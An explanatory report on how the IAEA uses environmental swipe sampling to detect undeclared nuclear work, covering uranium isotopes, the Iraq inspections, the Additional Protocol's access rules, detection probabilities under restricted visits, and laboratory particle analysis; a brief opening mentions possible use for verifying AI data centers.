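# How far environmental sampling makes up for short or restricted inspections, in Iran's nuclear program and at AI data centers

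## What environmental sampling is and what access it needs

Environmental sampling is the collection of dust, soil, water, plants or other material at or near a site so that a laboratory can search it for traces of nuclear material. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, relies on it to look for work that a government has not declared. Inspectors usually take swipe samples, which means they wipe a surface with a cotton cloth, bag the cloth and send it to a laboratory. The wiping takes minutes, so the method suits sites where the host allows only a short, escorted visit. People who want to verify agreements about artificial intelligence have begun to ask whether brief physical measurements at data centers could do a similar job.

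### Uranium, enrichment and plutonium

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of one element that differ slightly in weight. About 99.3% is uranium-238 and 0.7% is uranium-235, with a trace of uranium-234. Of these, only uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction, in which each atom that splits releases enough neutrons to split others. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. The isotopes are chemically identical and differ little in weight, so a plant has to repeat a small separation many times. According to *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a study by the US Congress's former Office of Technology Assessment, a centrifuge plant needs fewer than 20 successive stages to make reactor fuel and about 60 to make weapons material.

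| Material | Share of uranium-235 | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted uranium | below 0.7%, commonly about 0.3% | the waste stream of an enrichment plant |
| Natural uranium | 0.7% | ore, soil, rock, some concrete |
| Low enriched uranium | above 0.7% and below 20%; 3 to 5% for most power reactors | enrichment for fuel |
| Highly enriched uranium (HEU) | 20% or more; much higher for an effective weapon | enrichment for weapons and some reactors |

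Enrichment leaves far more waste than product. The amount of uranium-235 going in must equal the amount coming out, so each kilogram of product requires (p − w) / (f − w) kilograms of feed, where p, w and f are the uranium-235 shares of product, waste and feed. With natural feed at 0.7% and waste at 0.3%, a kilogram of 4% reactor fuel takes about 9 kilograms of natural uranium and leaves about 8 kilograms of depleted uranium as waste. A kilogram of 90% enriched uranium takes about 224 kilograms of natural uranium. Depleted uranium is therefore also evidence of enrichment, though the enrichment may have happened somewhere other than where the sample was taken.

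The other way to make a bomb is with plutonium, which forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons in a reactor. Workers must then separate it chemically from the spent fuel, a step called reprocessing. Plutonium is man-made, so inspectors need an explanation for any amount beyond the known fallout from bomb tests and accidents. Reactors also produce uranium-236, which forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting. Finding it in an enrichment plant shows that the plant has handled uranium from reprocessed fuel.

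All of this handling sheds particles. Moving a solid grinds off specks fine enough to pass through ventilation filters, and fluids under pressure seep past pump and valve seals. Enrichment plants also produce particles when they leak uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas at about 57°C. The leaked gas reacts with moisture in the air to form solid particles, which drift and settle. A leak can happen at any stage of enrichment, so the particles can range from depleted uranium up to the highest enrichment the plant ever reached. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that HEU dust in a plant that supposedly makes only reactor fuel is strong evidence that the plant once ran in another mode.

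Natural uranium is much weaker evidence because it is everywhere. Inspectors in Iraq found a building whose concrete contained 25 parts per million of uranium, close to the grade of a workable ore. Analysts therefore look for anthropogenic uranium, whose isotopes or chemical form show that people have processed it.

### The cloth and the kit

A sampling kit holds two pairs of latex gloves, six to ten cotton swipes and zip-lock bags, according to *Swipe check* (Dixit, 2016), an article in the IAEA's magazine. Technicians pack the kit in a clean room, and the inspector opens it only at the spot to be wiped. The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, removes the names of the country and location before sending samples to partner laboratories. Analysts there measure either single particles or the average content of the whole swipe.

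The precautions are necessary because the instruments can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium. A sphere of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram, so they can detect a single invisible speck, which someone may have carried in on their clothing. During the early work in Iraq, a scientist from an American national laboratory apparently carried particles from there to several sites, where colleagues unknowingly collected them. Inspectors have since worked in pairs. One handles the cloth and the other holds the bag, and they keep those roles all day.

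### Iraq in 1991

Before 1991, the IAEA mostly did accounting. A government declared its nuclear material, and inspectors measured it and checked the amounts against the operator's books. They did not ordinarily enter places that were not on their list, even neighboring buildings. Iraq exploited this by building prototype plants for weapons material alongside civilian facilities that inspectors were visiting, and the inspectors did not find them.

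The agreement that ended the Gulf War gave inspectors the right to examine any Iraqi site they suspected. But bombing had wrecked buildings, and Iraq had used the weeks between the end of the war and the first inspection to remove incriminating equipment and prepare cover stories for what was left. Inspectors had little to count and could not use ordinary measurement at destroyed sites, so, according to Dixit, they wiped cotton cloths over damaged items instead. The cloths picked up the full range of uranium, from depleted to highly enriched.

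During the first eight inspections in Iraq in 1991, the teams collected 464 samples of non-nuclear material, including smears, soil, vegetation, water, debris, and pieces of steel and graphite. Iraq was not known to have any enrichment capability, so finding any enriched or depleted uranium was a surprise. Even more surprising, some of the uranium was more depleted than any commercial enrichment process could have made it. That left lasers, which nobody thought Iraq had mastered, or electromagnetic separation, an inefficient technique that the United States had used for the Hiroshima bomb and then quickly dropped. Experts took some time to believe that Iraq had used electromagnetic separation. After three inspections, the evidence was strong enough that Iraqi officials admitted to the electromagnetic programme.

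The Office of Technology Assessment attributes that admission to the samples "and other means" together, so the Iraq case doesn't prove that sampling alone can settle a case. It is also weak evidence about short visits, because the inspectors had a Security Council mandate and access everywhere, returned repeatedly, and used each round's results to decide where to sample next.

IAEA staff told the Office of Technology Assessment that routine sampling would easily have caught Iraq's secret nuclear work in the 1980s. However, the office's study notes that a government that expects swipes will move its secret work away from the buildings where inspectors take them. But a separate site needs its own staff, power supply and guards, and satellites or informants may notice it.

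### From improvisation to routine

The IAEA then used similar techniques in South Africa, which had given up a small nuclear arsenal, and in North Korea, where the results helped show that the government's account of its plutonium did not match the reprocessing it had done. In 1993 the agency started Programme 93+2, an effort centred on environmental sampling to equip inspectors to search for undeclared work. Eleven countries hosted twelve field trials at known nuclear sites.

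Most trials confirmed what the hosts had declared, which was a weak test of the method because everyone knew what to expect. The unexpected findings tested it better. At Lucas Heights in Australia, swipes from a building where a small centrifuge project had closed 14 years earlier still carried enriched and depleted uranium. Some was more depleted than the Australian declaration implied, because the first test runs had used depleted uranium as feed, which the inspectors had not known. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, inspectors found plutonium in an enrichment plant and traced it to reprocessed uranium that the plant had taken in many years before. Other findings remained unclear. A particle of 30% enriched uranium at one site matched no past activity there, and a previous visitor may have brought it.

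The IAEA's Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, endorsed the general direction of the programme in March 1995, and the first class of inspectors began training in sampling that June. The IAEA concluded that its existing agreements already allowed swipes at declared sites, but that sampling beyond them required new legal authority. In May 1997, according to an IAEA account of the strengthened system, the Board approved a model text for a second treaty that each country could add to its safeguards agreement.

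### What inspectors may enter

Under a standard safeguards agreement, routine inspections cover the facilities and material that a government has declared. The IAEA can request a special inspection elsewhere, but this is an extraordinary step, and the agency must first show that it cannot do its job without access to that specific place.

The second treaty, the Additional Protocol, follows a template, the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1998). It requires a government to declare much more, including nuclear research that involves no nuclear material and the manufacture of certain equipment. It also allows short-notice visits, called complementary access, to check that nothing is missing from the declaration. The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice in writing, with its reasons. If inspectors are already at a declared site and want to see another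 building on it, the minimum is two hours, or less in exceptional cases. The host may send escorts, provided they do not delay the work. The IAEA may not use these visits to mechanically check every line of a declaration.

Inspectors' rights depend on where they are. In any building on a declared nuclear site, they may look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors and apply seals. The protocol also lets the IAEA name a location that the government has never declared, but inspectors may at first only take environmental samples there. They gain the right to visual observation and radiation measurements only if the sample results leave the question open. A government that cannot provide access must make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA by other means, such as sampling at a neighboring location. Sampling is therefore the first method inspectors have a right to use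 where suspicion is likely to be greatest, and for a while it may be the only one.

Under managed access, the host may also shroud equipment, close off areas or direct the inspectors' route to protect commercial secrets, physical security or information that would help others build weapons. These measures must not prevent inspectors from establishing whether undeclared nuclear work is present. Countries write such limits into their statutes. Under the U.S. Code, inspectors may carry out every activity the protocol permits at American locations, subject to the government's right to limit access, but pricing, personnel, patent and research data are excluded unless the protocol requires them.

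All these rules concern location-specific sampling, which means taking samples at a named place and in its immediate surroundings to answer a question about that place. Wide-area sampling uses samples from a set of places to answer a question about a region, such as whether there is a hidden plant anywhere in a valley. Under the protocol, the IAEA cannot ask for wide-area sampling until the Board has approved the technique and its procedures. Cost is one reason for caution. Rivers are fairly cheap to monitor, because a trace in the water can only have come from upstream, and in the mid-1990s the IAEA was sampling 50 river stations in Iraq every two years. Air is much harder to monitor because plumes shift with the wind and some releases are brief, so a network needs many stations, frequent visits and a laboratory to analyze all the samples. The IAEA judged air stations too expensive even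 in Iraq. In practice, inspectors need to know where to take samples first, and that information has to come from another source, often satellite images or intelligence.

By 30 June 2025, the protocol was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Iran applied it voluntarily from December 2003 to February 2006 and provisionally from January 2016 until 23 February 2021 (IAEA 2023). During the second period, on visits in 2019 and 2020, inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared places, according to the IAEA Director General.

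### The programme's size

Environmental sampling is now routine, though modest in scale. By 2021, inspectors had collected around 15,000 environmental samples from more than 450 locations in 84 countries, according to the IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear*. The IAEA counted 600 samples in 2023 and 633 in 2024. Its annual report for 2024 also lists 3,155 verification activities over 14,777 days in the field, 681 samples of nuclear material, 1,359 cameras operating or ready for use, and some 25,800 verified seals and containment systems. Even if each environmental sample came from a different activity, about four in five activities produced none.

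Complementary access is even rarer. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* counts 183 such visits among 3,011 field verifications that year, about 6%.

These proportions reflect the different purposes of the two kinds of sample. Inspectors use samples of nuclear material to check a government's accounts, and environmental samples to look for work missing from those accounts. A swipe from a storeroom may show that someone handled HEU there, but it cannot show whether eight kilograms have gone missing since March. To detect such a loss, the IAEA still needs scales, records, seals, and cameras that keep running after the inspectors leave.

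The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that sampling supplements conventional safeguards and does not replace them, but it saw room for some substitution. In 1995, inspectors were checking spent reactor fuel every three months in case a government diverted it to extract the plutonium. The office argued that these checks could become less frequent if swipes showed that a country was doing no reprocessing, since diverted fuel is of little use for a bomb until it is reprocessed. A government could get around this by shipping the fuel abroad, or by building a reprocessing plant and leaving it idle until the last moment, because an idle plant releases no material for swipes to pick up. The office considered both routes slow and uncertain enough to make less frequent checks acceptable, provided that other information about the country supported the change.

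That verdict was based on the assumption that inspectors would also carry out the rest of the inspection, so it is less useful where a host grants one brief visit and little else. Which parts of an inspection can samples from a few cloths replace?

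## Choosing where to swipe during a short visit

What inspectors can find in a short visit depends first on which surfaces they wipe, and they make much of that choice before they arrive. The Office of Technology Assessment advised against simply starting to collect samples on arrival. Inspectors need a plan that fits the suspected work, the terrain, the weather and the laboratory budget. If they suspect an enrichment plant, for example, they gain little by testing the air for the gases that reactors and reprocessing plants release.

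At a declared facility, the operator supplies much of the information used to choose where to swipe. Susilowati, in *Sampel Usap Lingkungan sebagai Alat Deteksi Canggih dan Efektif*, includes floor plans of the process areas and auxiliary buildings, which come mainly from a design questionnaire the operator fills in. Photographs and drawings of the equipment also help. Planners then work out how someone could misuse the plant and choose points as close as possible to where the material would escape.

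Planners have no questionnaire for an undeclared site, so they rely on satellite images, records of earlier visits and intelligence. The IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002) describes a database that inspectors had for the inspections in Iraq that resumed in 2002. It combined past inspections, Iraqi declarations, defectors' accounts and intelligence in enough detail to show that a device had moved from one side of a room to the other, and why. Inspectors have studied few other countries that closely.

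Inspectors can learn how to wipe a surface in a day or two, but learning to judge where to wipe takes longer. American experts have taught an annual week-long class in a closed nuclear facility in Georgia since 2011, according to *Training in Tbilisi nuclear facility provides new sampling perspectives for IAEA inspectors* (Brim, 2016).

### From the gate to the laboratory

In *Preparation and Consideration of Sample Collection in Undeclared Areas for Denuclearization Verification*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021) planned for sampling undeclared sites in a neighbor of South Korea that has agreed to give up nuclear weapons. They expected the host to limit both the time and the area, and perhaps to refuse a second visit. On arrival, the team would first measure radiation, then send unmanned vehicles instead of people to collect samples in any area above 100 microsieverts per hour. Kim and colleagues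 estimated that these preparations would take several hours on site, and they wanted a procedure ready for visits of under 24 hours.

Before going in, inspectors wipe their own clothing. Wagman's *Life cycle of a sample* shows that the kit contains cloths for these pre-inspection check samples. If a particle from the site later matches one from the clothing, the inspectors may have brought it with them, as the American scientist did in Iraq. A clean check cloth makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, because one wipe can miss a speck on a sleeve.

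*Environmental Sampling for IAEA Safeguards*, by Kuhn, Fischer and Ryjinski, describes a standard kit that normally holds seven cotton cloths, each about 10 centimetres square, a control swipe for comparison, and a form with instructions. The IAEA assigns each kit an identification number in advance. It chose cotton that contains very little uranium, and laboratories test cloths from each batch before inspectors use the rest.

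The inspectors then divide the handling of cloth and bag as usual, a protection they lose if the host admits only one of them. They wipe several cloths over the same place so that different laboratories can measure separate cloths and compare results, and at least one cloth can stay unopened in an archive in case a result looks odd. The inspectors must also record exactly where they wiped, because a positive result is much less useful if nobody knows which room it came from.

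Inspectors put each cloth in a small bag and then a larger one, and carry the package to the IAEA's laboratory or send it by secure transport. Screening, coding and analysis happen there or at partner laboratories, so the host cannot shorten them. On site, inspectors need time to check for radiation, find good surfaces, wipe them, bag the cloths and take notes. The results arrive after the inspectors have left, though. In Iraq they could return to follow up a surprising result, but on a single visit they have to choose every surface without knowing what the first cloth picked up.

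### Where old dust stays

Dust lasts longest where cleaners seldom reach. *Loose contamination survey methods*, an instrument maker's guide to checking workplaces for radioactive dust, lists ledges, corners, ventilation ducts, pipe runs, light fixtures, sinks and drain covers. A duct may have carried a room's air for years, and washing its inside means taking it apart. Mop water ends up in drains, so cleaning a room can add particles to them. Cracks and floor joints hold what a mop pushes into them.

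Equipment still carries its dust after being moved, so a storeroom or scrapyard can be as informative as the original workshop if inspectors can pick out the right items. Uranium hexafluoride is highly corrosive, and plants that handle it need special alloys, so a piece of such metal in a scrapyard is a good place to swipe. In Iraq, inspectors had a portable X-ray instrument that identified alloys on the spot.

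Doorways, corridors and changing rooms are worth swiping because people carry particles through them on their shoes and clothes. During field trials in the 1990s, swipes from common areas in enrichment plants gave results comparable to those from the process rooms. At Pelindaba in South Africa, even swipes from outside the buildings gave comparable results. This helps a team that cannot enter the process room, but a few small experiments would shed far less material than Pelindaba, which had produced the HEU for seven nuclear weapons. For research facilities, such as the one that housed the Australian centrifuge project, the Office of Technology Assessment found that swipes inside the building worked best.

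If the host has emptied a building or will not open it, inspectors can still wipe door frames, window ledges, chimneys, signs and waxy leaves. Kim and colleagues chose outdoor sampling because they assumed the host would already have hidden the important equipment. They would also take soil from the top five centimetres, where most radioactive fallout stays. But material spreads out as it travels, so the IAEA prefers indoor swipes when it can get them.

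### The chance of at least one hit

A simple formula shows how much the choice of surfaces matters. Let f be the share of reachable surfaces that hold a particle the laboratory would detect, and n the number of places the inspectors wipe. A single swipe misses with probability 1 − f. If the swipes are independent, all of them miss with probability (1 − f)^n, so the chance of at least one hit is:

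1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of reachable surfaces with a detectable particle | 5 swipes | 10 swipes | 45 swipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 10% | 36% |
| 5% | 23% | 40% | 90% |
| 30% | 83% | 97% | over 99.9% |

Choosing surfaces well can greatly reduce the number of swipes inspectors need. If 5% of surfaces hold a particle, inspectors who wipe at random need 45 swipes for a 90% chance of finding one. If they know the building well enough to pick surfaces with a 30% chance each, ten swipes give them a 97% chance. The 5% and 30% figures are illustrative, not taken from an inspected site.

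MacQueen (2007), in *Material-based Stratification*, used the same formula to plan searches for anthrax spores in buildings. MacQueen found that a team should take all its samples from the type of surface with the best chance of detection, or split them equally if it has no idea which type is better. In one example with ten samples and two materials, an equal split gave a 98% chance of detection. A split of eight and two gave 99% if the team guessed the better material and 67% if it guessed wrong. The advice to concentrate samples fails if the contamination is patchy and the favored surface is very small, which could easily be true of a few drain covers.

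Taking every swipe in the most likely places also carries a risk that did not arise with anthrax. A host who knows that inspectors always wipe ducts can replace the ducts. Inspectors could therefore keep a few cloths for places the host is unlikely to predict. *Design Combined Judgment Random*, from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, describes a planning method for cleanup work that combines targeted and random sampling. Clean results from the most likely places reduce the number of random samples needed to reach a given confidence.

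Random sampling alone needs far more swipes than a short visit allows. PNNL's *Presence/Absence Discovery Sampling (Discover Unacceptable Grid Cells)* gives the calculation for surfaces divided into wipe-sized squares. If 1% of a large area is contaminated, a team needs about 300 randomly placed swipes for a 95% chance of finding contamination, even if the laboratory never misses a particle. In *Experimental and Sampling Design for the INL-2 Sample Collection Operational Test*, Piepel, Amidan and Matzke (2009) planned 2,085 samples over five rounds, or more than 400 a round, for a test in a two-storey office building.

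### Why real swipes are not independent

The formula assumes that swipes are independent, but nearby surfaces tend to be contaminated together. Suppose a site has 20 rooms of equal size, and every surface in one of them is contaminated while the other 19 rooms are clean. The share f is then 5%, and the formula gives ten swipes a 40% chance of finding the contamination. The real chance is only 5% if inspectors take all ten swipes in one randomly chosen room, and 50% if they take one in each of ten different rooms. The formula can therefore overstate or understate the chance of detection, and spreading the swipes out helps when inspectors do not know which room is contaminated.

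For the same reason, swiping one ledge with all seven cloths in a kit adds little to the chance of finding a contaminated place. The cloths will probably all pick up particles or all miss, though using several makes the measurement of that ledge more reliable.

Inspectors can search more efficiently by wiping one cloth over several places. The IAEA at first took many samples from single points but later moved mainly to these composite samples, which Kuhn and colleagues say reduced laboratory work without losing sensitivity. If 5% of places hold a particle, the formula gives ten cloths a 40% chance of a hit when each covers one place, and 92% when each covers five separate places. However, inspectors can't tell afterwards which of the five places the particle came from, which matters little in a first search but more if the host later disputes the finding.

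### Restricting hours or restricting rooms

A host who shortens the visit mostly reduces the number of swipes, n. A host who closes rooms or forbids certain surfaces reduces the chance that each swipe finds something, f, which usually lowers the overall chance of detection more. Suppose inspectors planned ten swipes with a 30% chance each. If the host halves their time and they manage only five, their chance of at least one hit falls from 97% to 83%. If the host instead closes the storeroom and forbids them to open ducts and drains, they may be left with surfaces that have a 1% chance each. Ten swipes then give them about a 10% chance, and they would need about 230 to reach 90%. If the permitted surfaces hold no particles, for example because the walls have just been painted, a longer visit doesn't help.

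This comparison has limits because inspectors also use time on site to find good surfaces. A very short visit can therefore reduce both numbers, especially if the radiation check takes up most of it. Floor plans and photographs help because inspectors can use them to look for good surfaces before they arrive. In a large plant that ran for years, closing one room to inspectors may make little difference, since the corridor outside probably holds the same particles. Delay before the visit is a separate problem because it gives the host time to clean.

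Inspectors who negotiate a managed visit should therefore accept a shorter visit before they accept limits on which surfaces they can swipe. They could, for example, let the host cover a sensitive machine if they can still swipe its base and the duct above it.

### When the host restricts who touches the cloth

Inspectors ordinarily keep unused kits and finished samples under their own control at all times to prevent accidental contamination and tampering. They aim to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken account of where a sample has been and who could have touched it. Some hosts do not want foreign inspectors to take swipes at a sensitive site. At Parchin, an Iranian military complex, Iranian staff took the swipes in 2015 under IAEA monitoring.

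A sample wiped by the host's technician can still be good evidence if the inspectors control everything else. They have to bring the cloths and gloves and choose the exact spot. They also need an uninterrupted view, in person or through cameras they trust, from the moment the sealed bag opens until the cloth is back inside it. Then they must immediately take the bag, seal it and keep it. If the technician carries the cloth out of sight even briefly, the inspectors cannot rule out a swap.

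Letting the host wipe weakens a clean result more than a positive one. A host has no obvious reason to add incriminating particles, so it will struggle to explain HEU on a cloth that its own technician used. But a technician can press lightly, or wipe the part of a ledge that someone has just cleaned. If this halves the chance of picking up a particle, from 30% to 15% per swipe, the chance of at least one hit from ten swipes falls from 97% to 80%. If the technician also chooses the spots, the chance of a hit could be close to zero.

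If the host disputes a result, another laboratory can measure the spare cloth kept in the archive. The IAEA also mixes unmarked blank cloths and cloths with known traces in with the real samples it sends to its laboratories, to check how often they report particles on clean cloths or miss known traces. With these checks, inspectors can show that a particle came from a particular surface. They still have to find out how it got there, and the Office of Technology Assessment noted that a government might spread contamination deliberately to confuse them.

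## What a laboratory can learn from one particle

When a cloth reaches Seibersdorf, technicians measure the radiation it gives off and use X-rays to estimate how much uranium it carries. A cloth from a busy fuel plant can hold enough uranium to contaminate a laboratory that searches for single particles, so the IAEA screens each cloth before choosing a laboratory to analyse it. The IAEA can analyse no more than 20% of the environmental samples itself, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024). Partner laboratories analyse the rest.

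### The whole cloth or single particles

Almost all of this work uses mass spectrometers, which give atoms an electric charge, separate the resulting ions by mass and count them. The main choice is whether to measure the whole cloth at once or one particle at a time.

In bulk analysis, technicians burn the cloth to ash, dissolve the ash and measure the uranium and plutonium in the solution. For *High-Throughput Isotopic Analysis of Uranium Particles* (2025), Chasse interviewed chemists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, who rated bulk analysis unmatched in sensitivity and accuracy but slow and expensive. According to *Implementation of Mass Spectrometry for Bulk Analysis* (2014), new instruments at the IAEA made bulk measurements of the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 about five times more accurate.

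Bulk analysis gives only an average, which can hide a single unusual particle. Suppose a cloth from a fuel plant carries a microgram (a millionth of a gram) of uranium enriched to 4%, plus one particle of uranium enriched to 90% that is a micrometre (a thousandth of a millimetre) across. The particle contains about 5 picograms (trillionths of a gram) of uranium. It raises the average enrichment from 4% to 4.0004%, which nobody would notice, but an analyst who measured the particle by itself would see 90%.

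The IAEA therefore always orders particle analysis, and often also orders bulk analysis from a separate laboratory. Bulk analysis is better when the material is spread over many specks that are each too small to find, because dissolving the whole cloth can combine thousands of tiny traces of plutonium into a measurable amount.

### Finding the right particle

For particle analysis, technicians first move the dust from the cloth to a small flat disc. In a clean room, they suck it off with a vacuum device or shake it loose with ultrasound, as NS Energy describes. The disc may then hold a huge number of particles, since a microgram of uranium is enough for 200,000 particles a micrometre across. If only one of those were HEU, an analyst who picked 40 at random would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of including it.

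Most laboratories search the disc with secondary ion mass spectrometry (SIMS). The instrument sweeps a beam of oxygen ions over the surface, which knocks atoms loose. Some leave as ions, which a magnet sorts by mass. *Nuclear safeguards applications using LG-SIMS with automated screening capabilities*, by Peres, Hedberg and colleagues, calls SIMS the only technique that can both locate the particles of interest and measure their isotopes. Analysts usually work in two passes, as described in *Latest improvements in isotopic uranium particle analysis*. First, an automated scan maps the uranium particles on the disc and gives a rough enrichment for each. The analyst then measures all the isotopes in the interesting ones with a narrower beam.

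Ordinary dust interferes with this search because some molecules weigh almost the same as a uranium atom. A lead atom joined to an aluminium atom, for example, can have a mass of 235. Large-geometry SIMS uses a bigger magnet, which separates these molecules from uranium without losing most of the ions. The IAEA received its first large-geometry instrument in 2010. Poths, Sangely and Siegmund (2014) reported in *Application of LG-SIMS to Uranium Particles Analysis for IAEA Safeguards* that the instrument made rare particles easier to find, allowed more particles to be analysed per sample and improved the accuracy of uranium-234 and uranium-236 measurements.

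SIMS can also give a false enrichment if its beam hits two neighboring particles at once, because the instrument measures their isotopes together. A particle enriched to 90% and a natural uranium particle of the same size would look like a single particle at about 45%, and an inspector might then ask the host to explain material that never existed.

Tomita, Tomita and colleagues (2025), in *Accurate automatic analysis of individual uranium particles*, measured how often mixing between particles gives a wrong result, using test samples made from powders of known composition. Mixing made 22.5% of the results wrong with the conventional manual method and 57.5% with the conventional automatic one. When they first separated the particles with a fine needle under an electron microscope, all the results agreed with the known values, and the instrument measured 40 particles overnight without an operator.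 Error rates on real swipes depend on how crowded the disc is, so they should be lower for a sparse sample than in these tests.

### Selecting particles by their fission tracks

In the other established method, technicians mount the particles against a plastic sheet and put them in a reactor, where neutrons split some of the uranium-235 atoms. The fragments leave tracks in the plastic, and a particle of 90% enriched uranium leaves about 125 times as many as a particle of natural uranium of the same size. An analyst finds the densest clusters of tracks under a microscope, picks out the particles that made them and puts each one on a metal filament. Heating the filament drives off ions, which a mass spectrometer measures. This technique is called thermal ionization mass spectrometry (TIMS).

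Fission-track selection is very good at finding enriched particles in a lot of dust, but worse at finding depleted ones, which leave few tracks. It is also slow, because someone has to transfer every particle by hand. The Oak Ridge chemists noted that a laboratory often measures only a fraction of the thousands of particles on a swipe. *Single Particle Uranium Analysis by Triple Quadrupole Time of Flight Mass Spectrometry* (Romero, 2026) adds that many laboratories cannot use the method because it requires a neutron source.

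SIMS and fission-track TIMS are about equally accurate for some isotopes. *Comparison of AMS, TIMS and SIMS techniques for determining uranium isotope ratios* describes tests on single particles 1 to 7 micrometres across. Both methods measured the ratio of uranium-234 to uranium-235 to within 5%, and accelerator mass spectrometry (AMS) measured it to within 10%.

Laboratories can also combine these methods. In *Application of automated particle screening for effective analysis of individual uranium particles*, Esaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2016) used an automated SIMS scan to choose particles for TIMS, which avoids the need to irradiate them in a reactor.

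### What each isotope shows

A uranium dioxide sphere one micrometre across contains about 1.3 × 10^10 uranium atoms. The instrument detects only a small share of them. *Improved isotopic SIMS measurements of uranium particles for nuclear safeguard purposes* gives a figure of 1.2% for a large-geometry instrument. If it counts N ions of an isotope, the random error is about √N, so the relative error is 1/√N. For a natural particle of this size, that gives:

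| Isotope | Atoms in the particle | Ions counted | Error from counting alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium-238 | 1.3 × 10^10 | 150 million | 0.01% |
| Uranium-235 | 9 × 10^7 | 1.1 million | 0.1% |
| Uranium-234 | 7 × 10^5 | 8,400 | 1% |

Real errors are larger because calibration and background add to them. But the table shows why enrichment is the easiest thing to learn from a particle. Even one speck contains enough uranium-235 for an analyst to easily distinguish depleted, natural, low enriched and highly enriched uranium.

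Analysts can learn more about the feed and the enrichment process from uranium-234. Its share in natural uranium varies by several percent between ore deposits, so a precise measurement can help link a particle to one source of ore or rule out another. Centrifuges separate atoms by weight, and uranium-234 is even lighter than uranium-235, so they enrich both. Weapons-grade uranium from centrifuges contains roughly 1% uranium-234. A laser process tuned to uranium-235 alone would leave most of the uranium-234 behind. The ratio between the two isotopes can therefore help identify the enrichment process, which experts had to do in Iraq for the uranium on the cloths.

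A clear signal of uranium-236 means that at least some of the uranium has been in a reactor, though not necessarily in the country where the inspector took the swipe.

SIMS has trouble measuring uranium-236 in highly enriched particles because a uranium-235 atom that picks up a hydrogen atom has nearly the same mass. Separating the two would require resolving a mass difference of one part in 38,000, and these measurements usually resolve around one part in 3,000. Analysts instead measure how often uranium-238 picks up hydrogen and use that rate to estimate and subtract the false signal from uranium-235. In HEU the false signal can be larger than the real one, so small amounts of uranium-236 can't be reliably detected after the correction. A laboratory that needs to detect them would do better to use TIMS.

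Plutonium isotopes show how long the fuel stayed in the reactor. Plutonium made for weapons usually contains less than 7% plutonium-240, because operators remove the fuel early, while plutonium from spent power-reactor fuel often contains more than 20%.

Lützenkirchen (2010), in *How To Find the Needle in a Hay Stack*, compares the isotopic composition of particles to a fingerprint of the plant that produced them. The comparison is fair if inspectors have samples from the plant to match against, but less apt if they don't, because two plants of similar design that use similar feed can produce uranium with nearly the same isotopic composition.

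### Shape, fluorine and chemical form

Two particles with the same isotopes can come from very different work. A leak of uranium hexafluoride, the gas that enrichment plants use, produces particles that contain fluorine, whereas grinding a fuel pellet produces chips of uranium oxide. Fluorine in a particle is therefore good evidence that someone handled uranium hexafluoride. Its absence is weaker evidence that no one did, because particles lose fluorine over time, especially in humid air.

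Conventional instruments struggle to measure fluorine along with uranium. The Oak Ridge group solved this in 2024 by firing a laser at each particle. The resulting flash of light shows how much fluorine is present, and a mass spectrometer measures the uranium in the vapor. The chemists told Chasse that they can get both measurements for individual particles within minutes.

Analysts can also use an electron microscope to see whether a particle is a sphere, a jagged chip or a clump of smaller grains. Spheres often form when a material melts or condenses from a gas, and chips suggest cutting or grinding. Other elements in the particle can also indicate its source. For example, gadolinium alongside uranium suggests reactor fuel, because manufacturers add gadolinium to some fuel pellets to control the reaction.

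Donohue, Ciurapinski and colleagues (2008) show how analysts follow up a particle with an odd shape. They found spheres 9 to 12 micrometres across on swipes from a nuclear facility under safeguards. They examined the spheres with an electron microscope and X-rays, moved the interesting ones by hand, and then tested one for uranium with secondary ion mass spectrometry (SIMS). They left SIMS until last because it destroys the material it measures.

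A laboratory in Australia has automated much of this sequence. *Development of correlated FIB-ToF-SIMS and SEM-AM methods* (2026) describes software that searches for likely particles under an electron microscope, an ion beam that maps the elements in them, and large-geometry SIMS for the final isotope measurement. Shape and chemistry are still rarely conclusive without the isotopes, because several processes can make a round particle.

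### How old the particle is

The age of a uranium particle means the time since someone last purified the uranium. Uranium-234 slowly decays into thorium-230, and its half-life is about 246,000 years. Purification removes the thorium, which then builds up again at a known rate. For any age that matters here:

age in years = (thorium-230 atoms / uranium-234 atoms) / (2.82 × 10^-6)

The method works far better for HEU than for natural uranium. The natural particle in the table has about 7 × 10^5 atoms of uranium-234, and only about 40 of them turn into thorium-230 over twenty years. An HEU particle of the same size with 1% uranium-234 has about 1.3 × 10^8 atoms of uranium-234, and about 7,000 of them turn into thorium-230 in the same time.

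An instrument detects only a few percent of these atoms. *Uranium particle age dating, aggregation, and model age best estimators* (Groopman, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) with a beam that yields nearly 4% of the uranium atoms as counted ions and a smaller share of the thorium. At these rates, the HEU particle gives roughly 200 thorium counts. The random error is about 14 counts, or 7%, and the calibration adds about 3.5%. The analyst can therefore date the particle at 20 years, give or take about a year and a half.

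The natural particle gives about one count, and each count represents about twenty years. NIST's detector produces an average of 0.6 false counts in a 400-second measurement, so one count could easily be noise. For this reason, laboratories can rarely date a single natural-uranium particle. NIST's rate of false counts is unusually low. The manufacturer's specification allows up to 0.05 a second, or 20 in the same measurement.

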